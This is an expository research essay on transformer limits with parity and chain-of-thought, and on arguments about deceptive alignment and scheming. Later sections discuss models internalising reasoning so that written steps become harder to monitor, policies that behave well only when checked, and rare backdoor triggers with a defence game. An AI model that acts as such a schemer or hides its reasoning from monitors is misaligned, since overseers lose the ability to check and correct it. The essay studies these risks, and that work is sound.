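The bound is loose. For ten terms of degree 2 on 20 bits, the mathematical version needs about two billion examples, although there are only about a million possible inputs. A version that replaces one quantity with a measured estimate gives a useful guarantee with 8,192 examples. Either version can only guarantee success, so a large value doesn't prove that a function is hard. Majority on 101 bits has degree 101 and 2^100 terms, far too many for the theorem to cover, yet a single layer can compute it. Average sensitivity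 is a better guide here because it accounts for the size of each term, and majority's high-degree terms are small.

### Networks that keep a state

Recurrent networks such as the LSTM can store the running parity in their state, so one flipped bit changes the final state however long the input is. But they have to update their state in order, which slows training on long sequences, while transformers process all positions at once.

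Linear recurrent networks, which include state-space models such as Mamba, try to combine a stored state with fast training. In the simplest case, the state h is one number, and each new symbol x updates it by the rule

new h = a(x) × h + b(x).

For parity, we can start at h = 0 and leave h unchanged when x is 0. When x is 1, we set a = −1 and b = 1, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The input 1101 then takes the state through 1, 0, 0 and 1.

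Mamba's standard design does not allow a negative a. If a is ½ and b is 1, a run of ones takes the state through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, until the computer can no longer distinguish successive values. If a is 1, the state counts the ones, but the count grows without limit and another part of the network has to work out whether it is odd. When the state is a vector, a matrix replaces a, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which it scales certain directions. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proved that with finite precision, no such network can compute parity at every length if all the eigenvalues are positive or zero.

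A small change to the permitted weights, allowing eigenvalues between −1 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1, made parity learnable. After training on sequences of up to 40 bits, networks with the original range guessed randomly on lengths from 40 to 256, while those with the wider range scored perfectly. The change had no obvious drawback elsewhere, since modified language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters predicted ordinary text about as well as the originals.

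This doesn't contradict the earlier failures of gradient descent, because the recurrent network has to learn the parity of all the bits. The same update rule works at every length, so the network can learn from short sequences what it needs for long ones. A parity over a hidden subset of positions would still be hard to learn, because the gradients would barely depend on the target in any architecture.

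Parity is the simplest case of state tracking, which means working out the current state of something from a list of changes. A harder case is following several objects through a series of rearrangements, and negative eigenvalues help there too. The matrix that swaps two objects, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), leaves the sum of their values unchanged but reverses the sign of their difference, so one of its eigenvalues is −1.

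*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) reports that a single-layer state-space model learned to combine rearrangements once its matrix could depend on the input. Transformers do less well at transferring what they learn between sequence lengths. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers, and to a lesser extent Mamba, learned largely separate solutions for each length in experiments on rearrangements of five objects.

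### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Transformers are also limited in what they can compute in a single pass, even with ideal weights. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, everything they can compute this way lies in TC0. This is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates can check whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1. As the input gets longer, the number of gates may grow polynomially, but the number of layers must stay fixed.

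Parity also lies in TC0, since Rumelhart's network is a circuit of this kind with two layers. Tracking five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is probably outside TC0. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), this task is complete for the class NC1, which means any other state-tracking problem in that class can be converted into it. NC1 circuits have simple gates, but the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length. If TC0 and NC1 are different classes, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through sequences of every length in one pass.

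In practice, this limit may matter only for very long sequences of rearrangements. A circuit can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 rearrangements take ten rounds. If each round took two transformer layers, 32 layers would be enough for 65,536 rearrangements. This doesn't show that training would find such a solution.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows why both limits are needed. It points out that multiplying numbers and finding a median are in TC0, but their average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length, and transformers have trouble learning them. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph is just as sensitive and probably also outside TC0.

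### Whether the limit affects useful work

Transformers' limits could matter in practice. Hahn observes that evaluating a chain of nested negations amounts to computing parity, and Grazzi and colleagues note that following chess moves or evaluating computer code can be at least as hard as tracking five objects. But people rarely nest negations deeply, and they find sentences with several embedded clauses hard to follow. Hahn suggests that this may be why transformers handle language well despite their limits.

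A transformer can also fail for reasons unrelated to sensitivity. In the path-star task, a model is given a graph whose arms meet at a central point, and must list the nodes of the arm that ends at a given target. Models trained in the standard way could only guess which arm to choose, and one conjecture was that the task's sensitivity to a single token caused the failure. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) found little support for this. During training, the model is given the correct earlier nodes, so it can predict every node after the first by looking up one edge. Only predicting the first node provides training in search. Hiding some of the earlier nodes during training made the task learnable with the same type of model, at least on small graphs.

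Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, which makes parity much easier, so their scores are often poor evidence of what they can do in a single pass. When Amiri and colleagues gave parity problems to DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, both models wrote reasoning whose length grew at least in proportion to the length of the input.

A better test would require an immediate answer and vary sensitivity while keeping everything else similar. For instance, researchers could give a model short programs and ask for the final value of one variable. In half the programs, each line would swap two variables, so many lines would affect the result. In the other half, each line would overwrite a variable with a new value, so only the last relevant line would matter. If accuracy fell much faster with program length for swaps than for overwrites, sensitivity or state tracking would be the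 likely cause. To check that the architecture was responsible, researchers would train a transformer and a recurrent network on the same programs, using several training methods to exclude problems like the one Frydenlund found.

Researchers could apply the same idea to real documents by taking contracts or code that people use, changing one condition at a time, and recording how often the correct answer to a question changes and how often the model's answer does. If the model's answers changed about as often as they should on short documents but much less often on long ones, even when the relevant passages were easy to find, the bias towards low sensitivity would be a plausible cause of errors in useful work. If the two rates stayed close at the lengths people need, the bias would matter little for those tasks.

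## Whether intermediate steps remove the limits

Most of the hardness results so far apply to learners that see only inputs and final answers. Also showing the learner intermediate results can make the same targets much easier to learn. Suppose the target is a parity over 10 hidden bits out of 100, with bits written as +1 and −1. A learner that has to find all ten at once has about 1.7 × 10^13 possible subsets to choose from. Now suppose each example also shows the product of the first two hidden bits, then that product times the third bit, and so on up to the answer. Each of these nine values is the product of two numbers the learner can already see, so it only has to find the right pair. There are 4,950 possible pairs at the first step and 5,778 at the last, or about 48,000 over all nine steps. A wrong pair gives the right value on only half of all inputs, so 23 examples are enough to find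 every pair with 99% confidence.

Learners that work from averages also benefit from intermediate steps, because the right pair's product always matches the intermediate value and a wrong pair's product is uncorrelated with it. In the terms used for staircase functions, the intermediate steps replace one leap of ten bits with nine leaps of two bits.

The steps can also form a tree. Here the hidden bits are the second, third, fifth and eighth of eight:

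```
                x11 = x9·x10
               /             \
     x9 = x2·x3              x10 = x5·x8
        /  \               /             \
x1    x2    x3    x4    x5    x6    x7    x8
```

If x2, x5 and x8 are −1 and x3 is 1, then x9 is −1, x10 is 1 and the answer x11 is −1. The steps don't reduce the search on a problem this small, because there are only 70 subsets of four bits but 109 pairs to check over the three steps. They start to reduce it as the number of hidden bits grows.

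### Universal learners, given the right data

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) extends this idea from parity to any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently. It proves that for each such function there is a data set of worked steps from which even a linear next-token predictor learns a close approximation. A linear predictor scores each possible next token with a weighted sum over the tokens so far and outputs the token with the highest score.

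Two linear rules applied in sequence can compute the parity of two bits, which no single linear rule can do. For bits x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, the first rule outputs a token a, which is 1 if x₁ + x₂ is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. The second rule outputs the answer, which is 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2a is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. For the input 11, a is 1 and the second sum is 0, so the answer is correctly 0. Picking a token after each sum provides the nonlinearity that a linear rule lacks.

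Learning such a chain is no harder than learning its steps one by one. If a chain has 100 steps and the learned rule for each is wrong at most 0.05% of the time, the whole chain is wrong at most 5% of the time. Efficient algorithms for learning linear rules exist. Malach also used worked steps to train a network with 775 million parameters and no attention layers to multiply four-digit numbers. The network did about as well as a transformer with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained for arithmetic.

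Malach gets universality by putting the target's own algorithm into the data, whereas Abbe and Sandon put a learning algorithm into the network's starting weights. Malach's theorem doesn't show that anyone can produce that data. With a cipher, for example, someone who holds the secret key can write out every multiplication in a decryption, and a network could learn to decrypt from those steps. An attacker without the key can't write them out, and publishing them would reveal the key. The cipher results therefore still hold for learners that see only inputs and answers.

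### Training on the steps of a parity

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, compared training with and without intermediate steps when the number of hidden bits grows in proportion to the input length. They proved that without steps, gradient-based training does hardly better than guessing within a certain polynomial number of updates. The proof assumes small, worst-case errors in the gradients and a model that processes each example separately, which excludes Gaussian elimination and Abbe and Sandon's specially built networks. With correct steps, a one-layer transformer learns the parity in a single gradient update.

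The transformer contains a fixed function φ with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. If attention rests equally on two bits a and b, the output is φ((a + b)/2), which equals ab, so training only has to move attention to the right two positions. Attention is spread evenly at first, and the gradient for position j then contains a sum, over the other positions k, of the average of x_m·x_j·x_k across the examples, where x_m is the step to be learned. This average is 1 if x_j and x_k are the right pair and close to 0 otherwise, so only the two right positions get a consistent push.

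*Chain Of Thought Compression*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), calculates how quickly this push weakens when a value depends jointly on more than two positions. If the value depends on r of m visible positions, the signal shrinks in proportion to m^(−r), and the number of examples needed to detect it grows as m^(2(r−1)). With 100 visible positions, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, detecting a dependence on two positions takes 10^4 examples, on four takes 10^12, and on ten takes 10^36.

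Kim and Suzuki's one-update result also depends on a network designed for the task, in which φ multiplies pairs of bits and attention depends only on position. They also used teacher forcing, where the model continues from the correct earlier steps during training rather than from its own. Without teacher forcing, early mistakes spoil the later steps. The model can still learn in a number of updates that grows only logarithmically, but training then needs extra data to check the intermediate results.

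Lintilhac and Shaikh studied the parity of all T input bits, where there is no hidden subset to find and the difficulty comes from sharp minima. Their written steps are running parities, each combining the previous one with one new bit. With steps, the bound on the error of their idealised low-sharpness learner is approximately proportional to T, though some terms in its exponent also depend on T. Without steps, T multiplies terms in the exponent, so the bound grows exponentially. This agrees with the experiments, but both results are upper bounds, so the exponential one doesn't prove that training without steps fails.

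### The globality conjecture

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed the globality degree as a measure of when a transformer needs intermediate steps, in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* A target's globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, gives a noticeable amount of information about the answer. For a parity over ten hidden bits, any nine bits give no information and the counts give almost none, so the degree is ten. They conjecture that transformers trained from random weights can't efficiently learn targets whose degree keeps growing with the input length, even targets the transformers could represent. Lintilhac and Shaikh note that nobody has proved the general version.

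The parity of all the bits has degree zero, because the number of ones determines it. The conjecture therefore doesn't explain why transformers have trouble with that function, but sensitivity does.

How hard a chain of steps is to learn depends on the degree of its hardest step, given the earlier ones. Building a parity by combining two bits at a time keeps this degree at two. According to *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, giving the model room to write intermediate steps doesn't remove the barrier if training doesn't indicate what to write there. Supervising every step does remove it, but the trained model may then do badly on inputs unlike its training data. The paper's remedy is an "inductive scratchpad", in which each new state depends only on the question and the previous state, so that a rule learned on short chains can carry over to longer ones.

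### How many steps a transformer needs

Amiri and colleagues proved lower bounds on how many tokens transformers with hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads must write. The table compares these bounds with the lengths of the shortest chains they constructed, ignoring constant factors.

| Task | Minimum tokens | Shortest known chain |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Multiplying two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N |
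| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Finding whether a path connects two of V points in a graph with E links | E log V | E log V |

Hahn's argument, which fixes some input bits to draw attention heads away from the rest, also applies to written tokens. Once those bits are fixed, each token depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing those few bits for every token determines the whole chain and the answer while leaving many input bits free. Changing any free bit would change the parity, so a chain this short cannot compute it.

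In their experiments on parities of up to 500 bits, transformers still succeeded when the chain included only about every third running parity. Replacing the steps with identical filler tokens helped much less. Amiri and colleagues proved that, under the same assumptions, no polynomial number of filler tokens is enough for parity.

The bounds apply to hard attention, and the previous section described soft-attention transformers that compute parity without intermediate tokens. Malach also showed that parities need only about log n intermediate tokens if the rule that produces each token can be more complex. It is not yet known whether an ordinary transformer can learn to use chains that short.

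### Where the steps come from

Programs can write out the steps of a multiplication, and people have published worked solutions to many mathematics problems. But anyone who can write the steps for a hidden parity already knows which subset of the bits it uses. Reinforcement learning might remove the need for someone to supply the steps, because the model writes its own attempts and training reinforces those that earn a reward.

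Whether reinforcement learning can teach the intermediate steps depends on what earns the reward. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) finds that when only the final answer earns a reward, the gradient for parity contains little information about the hidden subset, which is the original difficulty. When each step earns its own reward, a one-layer transformer learns the whole chain in one update. Supervised training without teacher forcing needs one update per step, because the labels for later steps are useful only once the earlier steps are right.

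Step rewards avoid that delay because they score each step based on what the model wrote before it. In the tree above, a model that got x9 wrong would still earn a reward for correctly multiplying its wrong x9 by x10. Supervised training with teacher forcing also learns all the steps at once, so the kind of feedback matters more here than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning. But rewarding each step requires knowing which pairs are correct.

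*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, by Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), estimates how many attempts a model needs to find a correct chain without such a judge. If the model starts by choosing each position at random from about d options, its chance of writing a correct chain over ℓ hidden bits is on the order of d^(−(ℓ+1)). The +1 in the exponent accounts for stopping at the right point. For ten hidden bits out of 100, the model would need roughly 10^22 attempts for one success.

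A curriculum can make the number of attempts polynomial. The trainer can reward a parity of one hidden bit, then of two, and so on, so that each new stage takes only about 100 attempts per success. Or the trainer can give the model most of a correct chain and gradually shorten the part it is given. The first method requires a series of easier tasks that lead to the target, like the successive environments that would let evolution find a long parity, and the second requires a correct chain. Neither method can learn a hidden parity from its final labels alone.

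Correct steps can also be unhelpful if they come from several sources. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) studied sources that always agree on the answer but reach it by different steps. Suppose two sources cover different inputs, and the learner knows which source wrote each example. The learner can imitate each source on the inputs it covers, but may not be able to tell which one to imitate on a new input. Joshi and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can reliably do noticeably better than guessing in the worst case. They constructed sources whose steps reveal nothing beyond the answer on the inputs they cover, but would be informative on the other inputs.

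A random, unlabelled mixture of sources can be just as hard if the number of sources grows slowly with the size of the problem, even though a small set of examples from any one of those sources would be enough. An efficient learner can also succeed if it chooses which examples to have explained and receives the explanations in small batches, each from a single source. These are worst-case results, and mixed data may cause far less trouble in practice. Still, they give a theoretical reason for developers' common practice of filtering worked solutions for consistent style as well as correctness.

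### Moving the steps inside the network

A model trained with written steps may later be able to do without them. Deng and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on arithmetic problems with the steps written out, then gradually removed the steps. The resulting models could multiply without writing intermediate steps, a skill that direct training had failed to produce.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of this method works for parities. In the tree above, the first stage of training shows the network x9, x10 and x11, and the first layer learns to multiply the right pairs. The second stage replaces x9 and x10 with zeros. The first layer now computes both values internally, and the second layer learns to multiply them to get x11. With k hidden bits, the method needs log₂ k layers and the same number of stages,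 so 1,024 hidden bits need ten of each. The trained network gives the answer in a single pass.

The hardness theorems concern training on answers alone, so this result doesn't contradict them. However, the proof relies on an artificial setup. The network's attention pattern includes the shape of the tree, though not the hidden bits, and training rounds the weights to whole numbers after each update.

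In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer when the trainer removes steps one at a time. They also trained four-layer transformers to keep a running total modulo a small number for up to 25 steps. Some learned to give the final total directly, even though they had fewer layers than steps. For the same number of parameters, wide networks did this more reliably than deep ones, which suggests that the networks don't simply carry out one written step in each layer. As the networks internalised more steps, their accuracy fell on inputs whose totals were distributed differently from those in training. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that work well only on familiar inputs.

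Li and colleagues say internalising should fail when training hides a step that the network hasn't yet learned to compute internally. The next step then depends on four earlier values instead of two, and the signal for it becomes far weaker. Huang and colleagues' curriculum avoids this because each layer has learned its pairs before the trainer hides their products. Li and colleagues train the hidden values to match the written steps they replace, and report accuracy comparable to written reasoning at 54 times the speed.

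### What the limits imply for readable reasoning

If a model can't do a computation in a single pass, it has to write down intermediate results, which developers can inspect to monitor some of the reasoning of a model they don't fully trust. The filler-token result supports this, because it rules out one way for a model to do a parity-like computation without writing anything informative.

That protection applies only to computations that are too long or too sensitive for one pass, and a harmful decision might need only a few simple inferences. The theorems require the written tokens to carry information, but people don't have to be able to understand it. Training that rewards only correct answers does not directly encourage clear notation.

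Training can also remove a model's need to write out intermediate steps. Huang and colleagues' network computes its parity at positions that contain only zeros. This is consistent with the result about filler tokens because the network's number of layers grows with the number of hidden bits, whereas Amiri and colleagues hold the number of layers fixed. Written steps take time and computing power, so developers have a commercial reason to shorten them even if nobody wants to hide anything. Models might learn to write less without a deliberate curriculum, since Tsilivis and colleagues found that training on a mixture of long and short chains could be enough. A model that writes fewer steps would be harder to monitor and, if Tsilivis and colleagues' results on unfamiliar inputs carry over, less reliable.

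These proofs and experiments use small or simplified networks, so they don't show how much reasoning a large language model could internalise. Researchers could measure this using tasks with an adjustable number of dependent steps, such as following a chain of references through newly invented records. They would first find the longest chain a model can follow when it must answer immediately, then fine-tune it on progressively shorter written solutions and measure again. They would repeat this with different numbers of layers and amounts of training. If the longest chain stopped growing at a length that depended on the number of layers, the architecture would set a limit that developers could rely on. If it kept growing with more training, readable steps would depend on developers choosing to preserve them.

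Researchers should also test the same models on tasks that the fine-tuning didn't cover. If learning to do arithmetic without written steps also let a model make longer plans without writing them down, developers trying to cut costs could accidentally lose readable reasoning. If the gain stayed within arithmetic, someone would have to train the steps away separately for each kind of task. Finally, researchers could change one written step and let the model continue. If the answer changes to match, that shows the model was using the step. An unchanged answer suggests that it had computed the result elsewhere.

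## Arguments about which goals and policies training selects

Suppose developers train an agent on a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and at least two policies do perfectly here: go to the coin, or go right. They differ only when someone puts a coin on the left. Both fit the training data, so the agent's inductive bias determines which one it learns, as with the classifier that could go by the bird or by the background.

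Moving the coin in some of the training levels would distinguish these two. But it would not expose a policy that collects coins for as long as developers can retrain the agent and does something else once they can't, because such a policy by definition behaves the same as one that always collects coins on every training level, however many there are. The dispute is over how likely training is to produce something like it.

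Arguments about which goals training selects often start from Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012), which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A brilliant planner might care only about making paperclips, for example. The thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. It is a reply to people who expect any sufficiently intelligent system to become benevolent by itself, but it gives no probability for any goal. Similarly, the universal approximation theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist without showing that training finds them. Someone could accept the orthogonality thesis and still expect training to produce the intended goal nearly every time.

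### The premises of deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues set out the modern account of deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). A deceptively aligned model behaves as its trainers want during training in order to pursue a different goal later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such models schemers. The case for expecting them needs roughly five premises:

1. The model has goals, in the sense that it chooses actions for their expected results.
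2. It knows that it is in training and what its trainers reward.
3. Its goals extend beyond the current episode, the stretch of time over which training directly rewards good results.
4. Performing well now serves those goals, because poor performance would lead training to change them and a chance to act on them will come later.
5. Among the models that perform equally well, training selects one like this.

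Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that a trained network is a set of habits tied to contexts, and that a goal is an observer's summary of those habits, not something inside the network that drives its behaviour. In their example, a hospital's planning system asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Searching through more plans would turn up ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating, but would not lead the system to blackmail the hospital. This is a good reason not to treat an internal score as the system's goal. It is less convincing for models trained directly on long tasks full of obstacles, where a model earns reward by choosing actions for their results.

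Published estimates of the probability of scheming differ enormously. Carlsmith gives about 25% for a model that is goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat better than human, if developers train it with standard methods on long real-world tasks. Belrose and Pope give perhaps 0.1% or less for scheming that arises spontaneously, and Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, also gives a far lower estimate than Carlsmith. Some of the gap exists because Carlsmith's figure assumes the first two premises. Multiplying probabilities across premises could explain much of the rest. If each of the five premises had a probability of 75% given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a probability of about 24%, compared with 0.1% if each had a probability of 25%. Nobody reached their estimate this way, but the calculation shows how fairly ordinary disagreements about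 each step can produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than 200.

### Counting goals

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) compares three kinds of model that behave perfectly in training, and likens them to people who follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to work out what it requires and do that. Blaise Pascal has other interests, but follows it for fear of hell. A model can share the trainers' exact goal in essentially one way and defer to their wishes in several, but almost any long-term goal could motivate a deceptive model, the kind that resembles Pascal. If training picked one of these goals at random, the model would almost certainly be deceptive.

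Carlsmith discusses a strict argument of this form but relies more on a looser one, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits this looser argument is not especially principled.

Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalise. They point to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. The examples rule out all but about 10^430,096,561 of them, and nearly all of those are useless on new problems, yet the network generalised. Networks generalise even though they can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks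 to fit their training data and fail elsewhere, and these scored below 53% on new data, where chance was 50%. Networks trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5%. The bad solutions were often close to the good one in weight space.

Hubinger and others answered that the argument should count weight settings rather than functions, because training selects weights and some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others. Suppose, for illustration, that every program is 1,000 bits long and any bits it doesn't need can take any value. A general rule for addition that needs 200 bits leaves 800 free, so 2^800 programs implement it. If storing the training answers takes 900 bits, only 100 remain to determine what happens on other inputs. There are then 2^100 memorising programs, which might compute 2^100 different functions, but the programs that implement the general rule outnumber them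 by 2^700 to 1. Counting programs is therefore another form of the simplicity-biased prior from earlier sections, and it predicts that learners generalise.

The same correction changes the argument about goals. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes calls the counting and simplicity arguments "two sides of the same coin", because a goal with a shorter specification leaves more bits free to vary. A long list of possible bad goals is therefore not evidence by itself, since each goal has to be weighted by how likely the learner is to acquire it.

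So the uniform count fails, but Belrose and Pope's much stronger conclusion doesn't follow. The addition network's test problems came from the same pool as its training problems, and a schemer would do well on such a test too. Belrose and Pope also cite a finding by John Miller and colleagues that, across many tasks, results on familiar data predict results on somewhat different data. That is reassuring about crude failures, such as going right instead of to the coin, but it is weak evidence against a policy that behaves well only when someone can check. Developers also choose and adjust their data until a network generalises as they want, so its success doesn't show that the bias would favour what humans want without that work.

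Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that current training methods will give advanced AI systems preferences very unlike ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they support this claim with an analogy to evolution and offer no theory that data could refute.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to show the problem with counting arguments. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The probability depends on how we choose the chord, and the share of goals that are dangerous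 likewise depends on how we describe the space of goals.

One commenter objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any description. The essay's author replied that legs would be just as rare among all possible genomes for animals at least as intelligent as a mouse, yet evolution readily produces them. The reply shows that selection can commonly produce a rare trait, but not that friendliness is such a trait. The author still thinks that counting possible goals provides some evidence, though the evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how developers actually train systems.

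### Simplicity and speed

Hubinger's more careful version of the argument divides a model into knowledge of the world, a procedure for finding good plans, and an objective. Every model that does well needs much the same knowledge and planning ability, so the difference in description length lies mainly in the objective. As trainers ask for more complicated things, a full copy of their goal gets longer, while a deceptive model's goal, such as "gold coins for ever", stays the same length. If training favours short descriptions, it should select the deceptive model at some level of complexity.

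Carlsmith thinks a schemer probably saves little by having a simpler goal than an aligned model. To imitate an aligned model, a schemer has to represent in detail what its trainers want. An aligned model needs the same representation, plus something that directs its plans toward what the trainers want. If the model represents a million concepts, picking out one takes about 20 bits, however complicated the concept is. A schemer also has to pick out its own goal, so it saves fewer than 20 bits.

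Whether 20 bits is a lot depends on the learner. In Solomonoff's scheme, each extra bit halves the weight, so 20 bits give an advantage of about a million to one. In a real network, the advantage could be far smaller or be outweighed by other influences. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of his report, Carlsmith complains that people are often vague about what they mean by simplicity and how SGD is supposed to favour it.

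Scheming also takes extra computation. The model has to work out that playing along serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to stop. Hubinger agrees that a preference for speed counts against deceptive models, but he doubts that it will prevent them, because he thinks training that favours speed generalises badly. He cites translation networks of different sizes, whose error on new text was worst when they were about large enough to fit the training data, so choosing the smallest network that fits would be a poor strategy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a network with fewer weights does less computation but also has fewer numbers to specify, so the result doesn't cleanly separate speed from simplicity.

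Carlsmith guesses the opposite, that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a shorter description. He adds that trainers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure or making them reason in readable text. But he concedes that it might be too small to affect the outcome, since a few more steps would hardly matter on a task that takes thousands of steps of reasoning.

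Byrnes also argues that the comparison should count only the additional bits needed to turn a capable planner into a schemer. Long-term planning and deception are complicated abilities, and a randomly chosen network almost certainly lacks them. But if developers are training a system powerful enough to be dangerous, training has already produced many of those abilities because they are useful for other things. Nobody has measured how many additional bits scheming would require.

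### The path of training

These comparisons assume that training ends up with much the same solution whatever happens on the way. Hubinger calls this low path dependence. In 2022 he thought it slightly more likely than the alternative, partly because of grokking, in which networks eventually settle on an exact algorithm. He also cited the finding by Mingard and colleagues that SGD produces functions with roughly the probabilities that random sampling would give. But copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised very differently. The degree of path dependence may depend on the training method. In the experiments of Das and colleagues, the effect of the starting weights persisted under plain SGD but disappeared under a well-tuned version.

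If the path does matter, Hubinger expects the model to acquire rough substitutes for the trainers' goal early in training, such as a crude coin detector. It would also learn about the world, eventually including how its training works. Improving the coin detector would bring smaller and smaller gains, so the model would soon have learned more about what its trainers want than its goals reflect. Training could close this gap in two ways.

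Training can replace the model's rough goals with a pointer to its knowledge of what the trainers want. The pointer can be wrong in some cases, just as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees usually follows its mother but sometimes follows a person. Each such error lowers performance, and correcting them all may take many steps. Training can instead make the rough goals long-term. A model whose goal is to collect as many coins as possible over its whole future has a reason to act on everything it knows about its trainers' wishes right away, so that they don't modify it. Hubinger considers this the shorter path because one change brings the full improvement.

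It may not be one change, though, because gradient descent makes many small adjustments, and each has to reduce the loss. Caring slightly more about the distant future improves performance only if the model already reasons that performing well in training serves its long-term goals. Carlsmith points out that before then, training penalises long-term goals whenever they lead the model to give up reward in the current episode. The order of training matters too. Large language models learn a great deal about what people want from ordinary text before developers train them to carry out tasks, so a good pointer might be easy to form by then. But they also learn a great deal about how AI training works, which makes the deceptive path easier too.

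The two sides also draw opposite conclusions about what happens after a model starts scheming. Any long-term goal now produces the same good behaviour, so Hubinger argues that gradients from the task stop changing the goal and it becomes fixed. Carlsmith worries that the goal may drift if nothing in training holds it in place. A model that expected this would have less reason to scheme, since its good behaviour would help whatever goal it had later, which might not be its current one. Hubinger's argument requires the goal to be separate from the parts of the network that training continues to adjust. That is unlikely if a network's goals are spread across many habits, as Belrose and Pope believe.

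### Rare triggers

Belrose and Pope also give a positive reason to expect good behaviour. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, but a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. There is good evidence for this bias, including Hahn and Rofin's experiments with transformers. However, the bias offers little protection against behaviour that is abrupt but rare.

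A hypothetical policy that misbehaves only when ten given bits are all 1 illustrates why, though it is not a model of any real system. This is the low-sensitivity function from the first section. When all ten bits are 1, flipping any one of them changes the behaviour. In each of the ten settings with a single 0, only flipping that 0 does. The average sensitivity is therefore 20/1,024, or about 0.02. The parity of the same ten bits has an average sensitivity of 10, about 500 times as high.

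Making the trigger rarer lowers the average sensitivity further, to about 0.00000006 with 30 bits instead of ten. Even if the policy's normal behaviour is complicated, adding the trigger raises its average sensitivity by at most the same amount. A bias against sensitive functions might therefore stop a network from learning parity but have almost no effect on whether it learns to misbehave on one input in a billion.

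Other biases might work against such a trigger. Specifying which ten of 100 bits matter takes about 44 bits, so a bias toward short descriptions would count against adding an arbitrary trigger, and if the trigger never occurs in training, adding it would not improve the fit to the data. But a model may already represent some conditions, such as whether a person is supervising it, for other purposes, and making behaviour depend on one of those would take a much shorter description. The sensitivity calculation also assumes that all inputs are equally likely, and nobody has a good way to calculate how sensitive the function "behave well until an opportunity arises" is over realistic text.

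### Learning as a defence

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use a game between an attacker and a defender to study when the defender could detect a rare trigger as it fires. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f from some class. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker chooses a second function f* from the class, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must tell which. The defender can inspect the function and see its outputs on random inputs.

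The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger, because otherwise defence can be impossible. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger could choose f to output 1 on it and f* to output 1 on a random other input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function whose single 1 is unrelated to the input being checked.

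If the trigger is random, a defender can train a fresh learner on a sample of the suspect function's outputs and have it predict the output on the input in question. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes the majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the suspect function's output differs from it. The samples must be large enough to learn f, but small enough that most of them contain no input on which f and f* differ.

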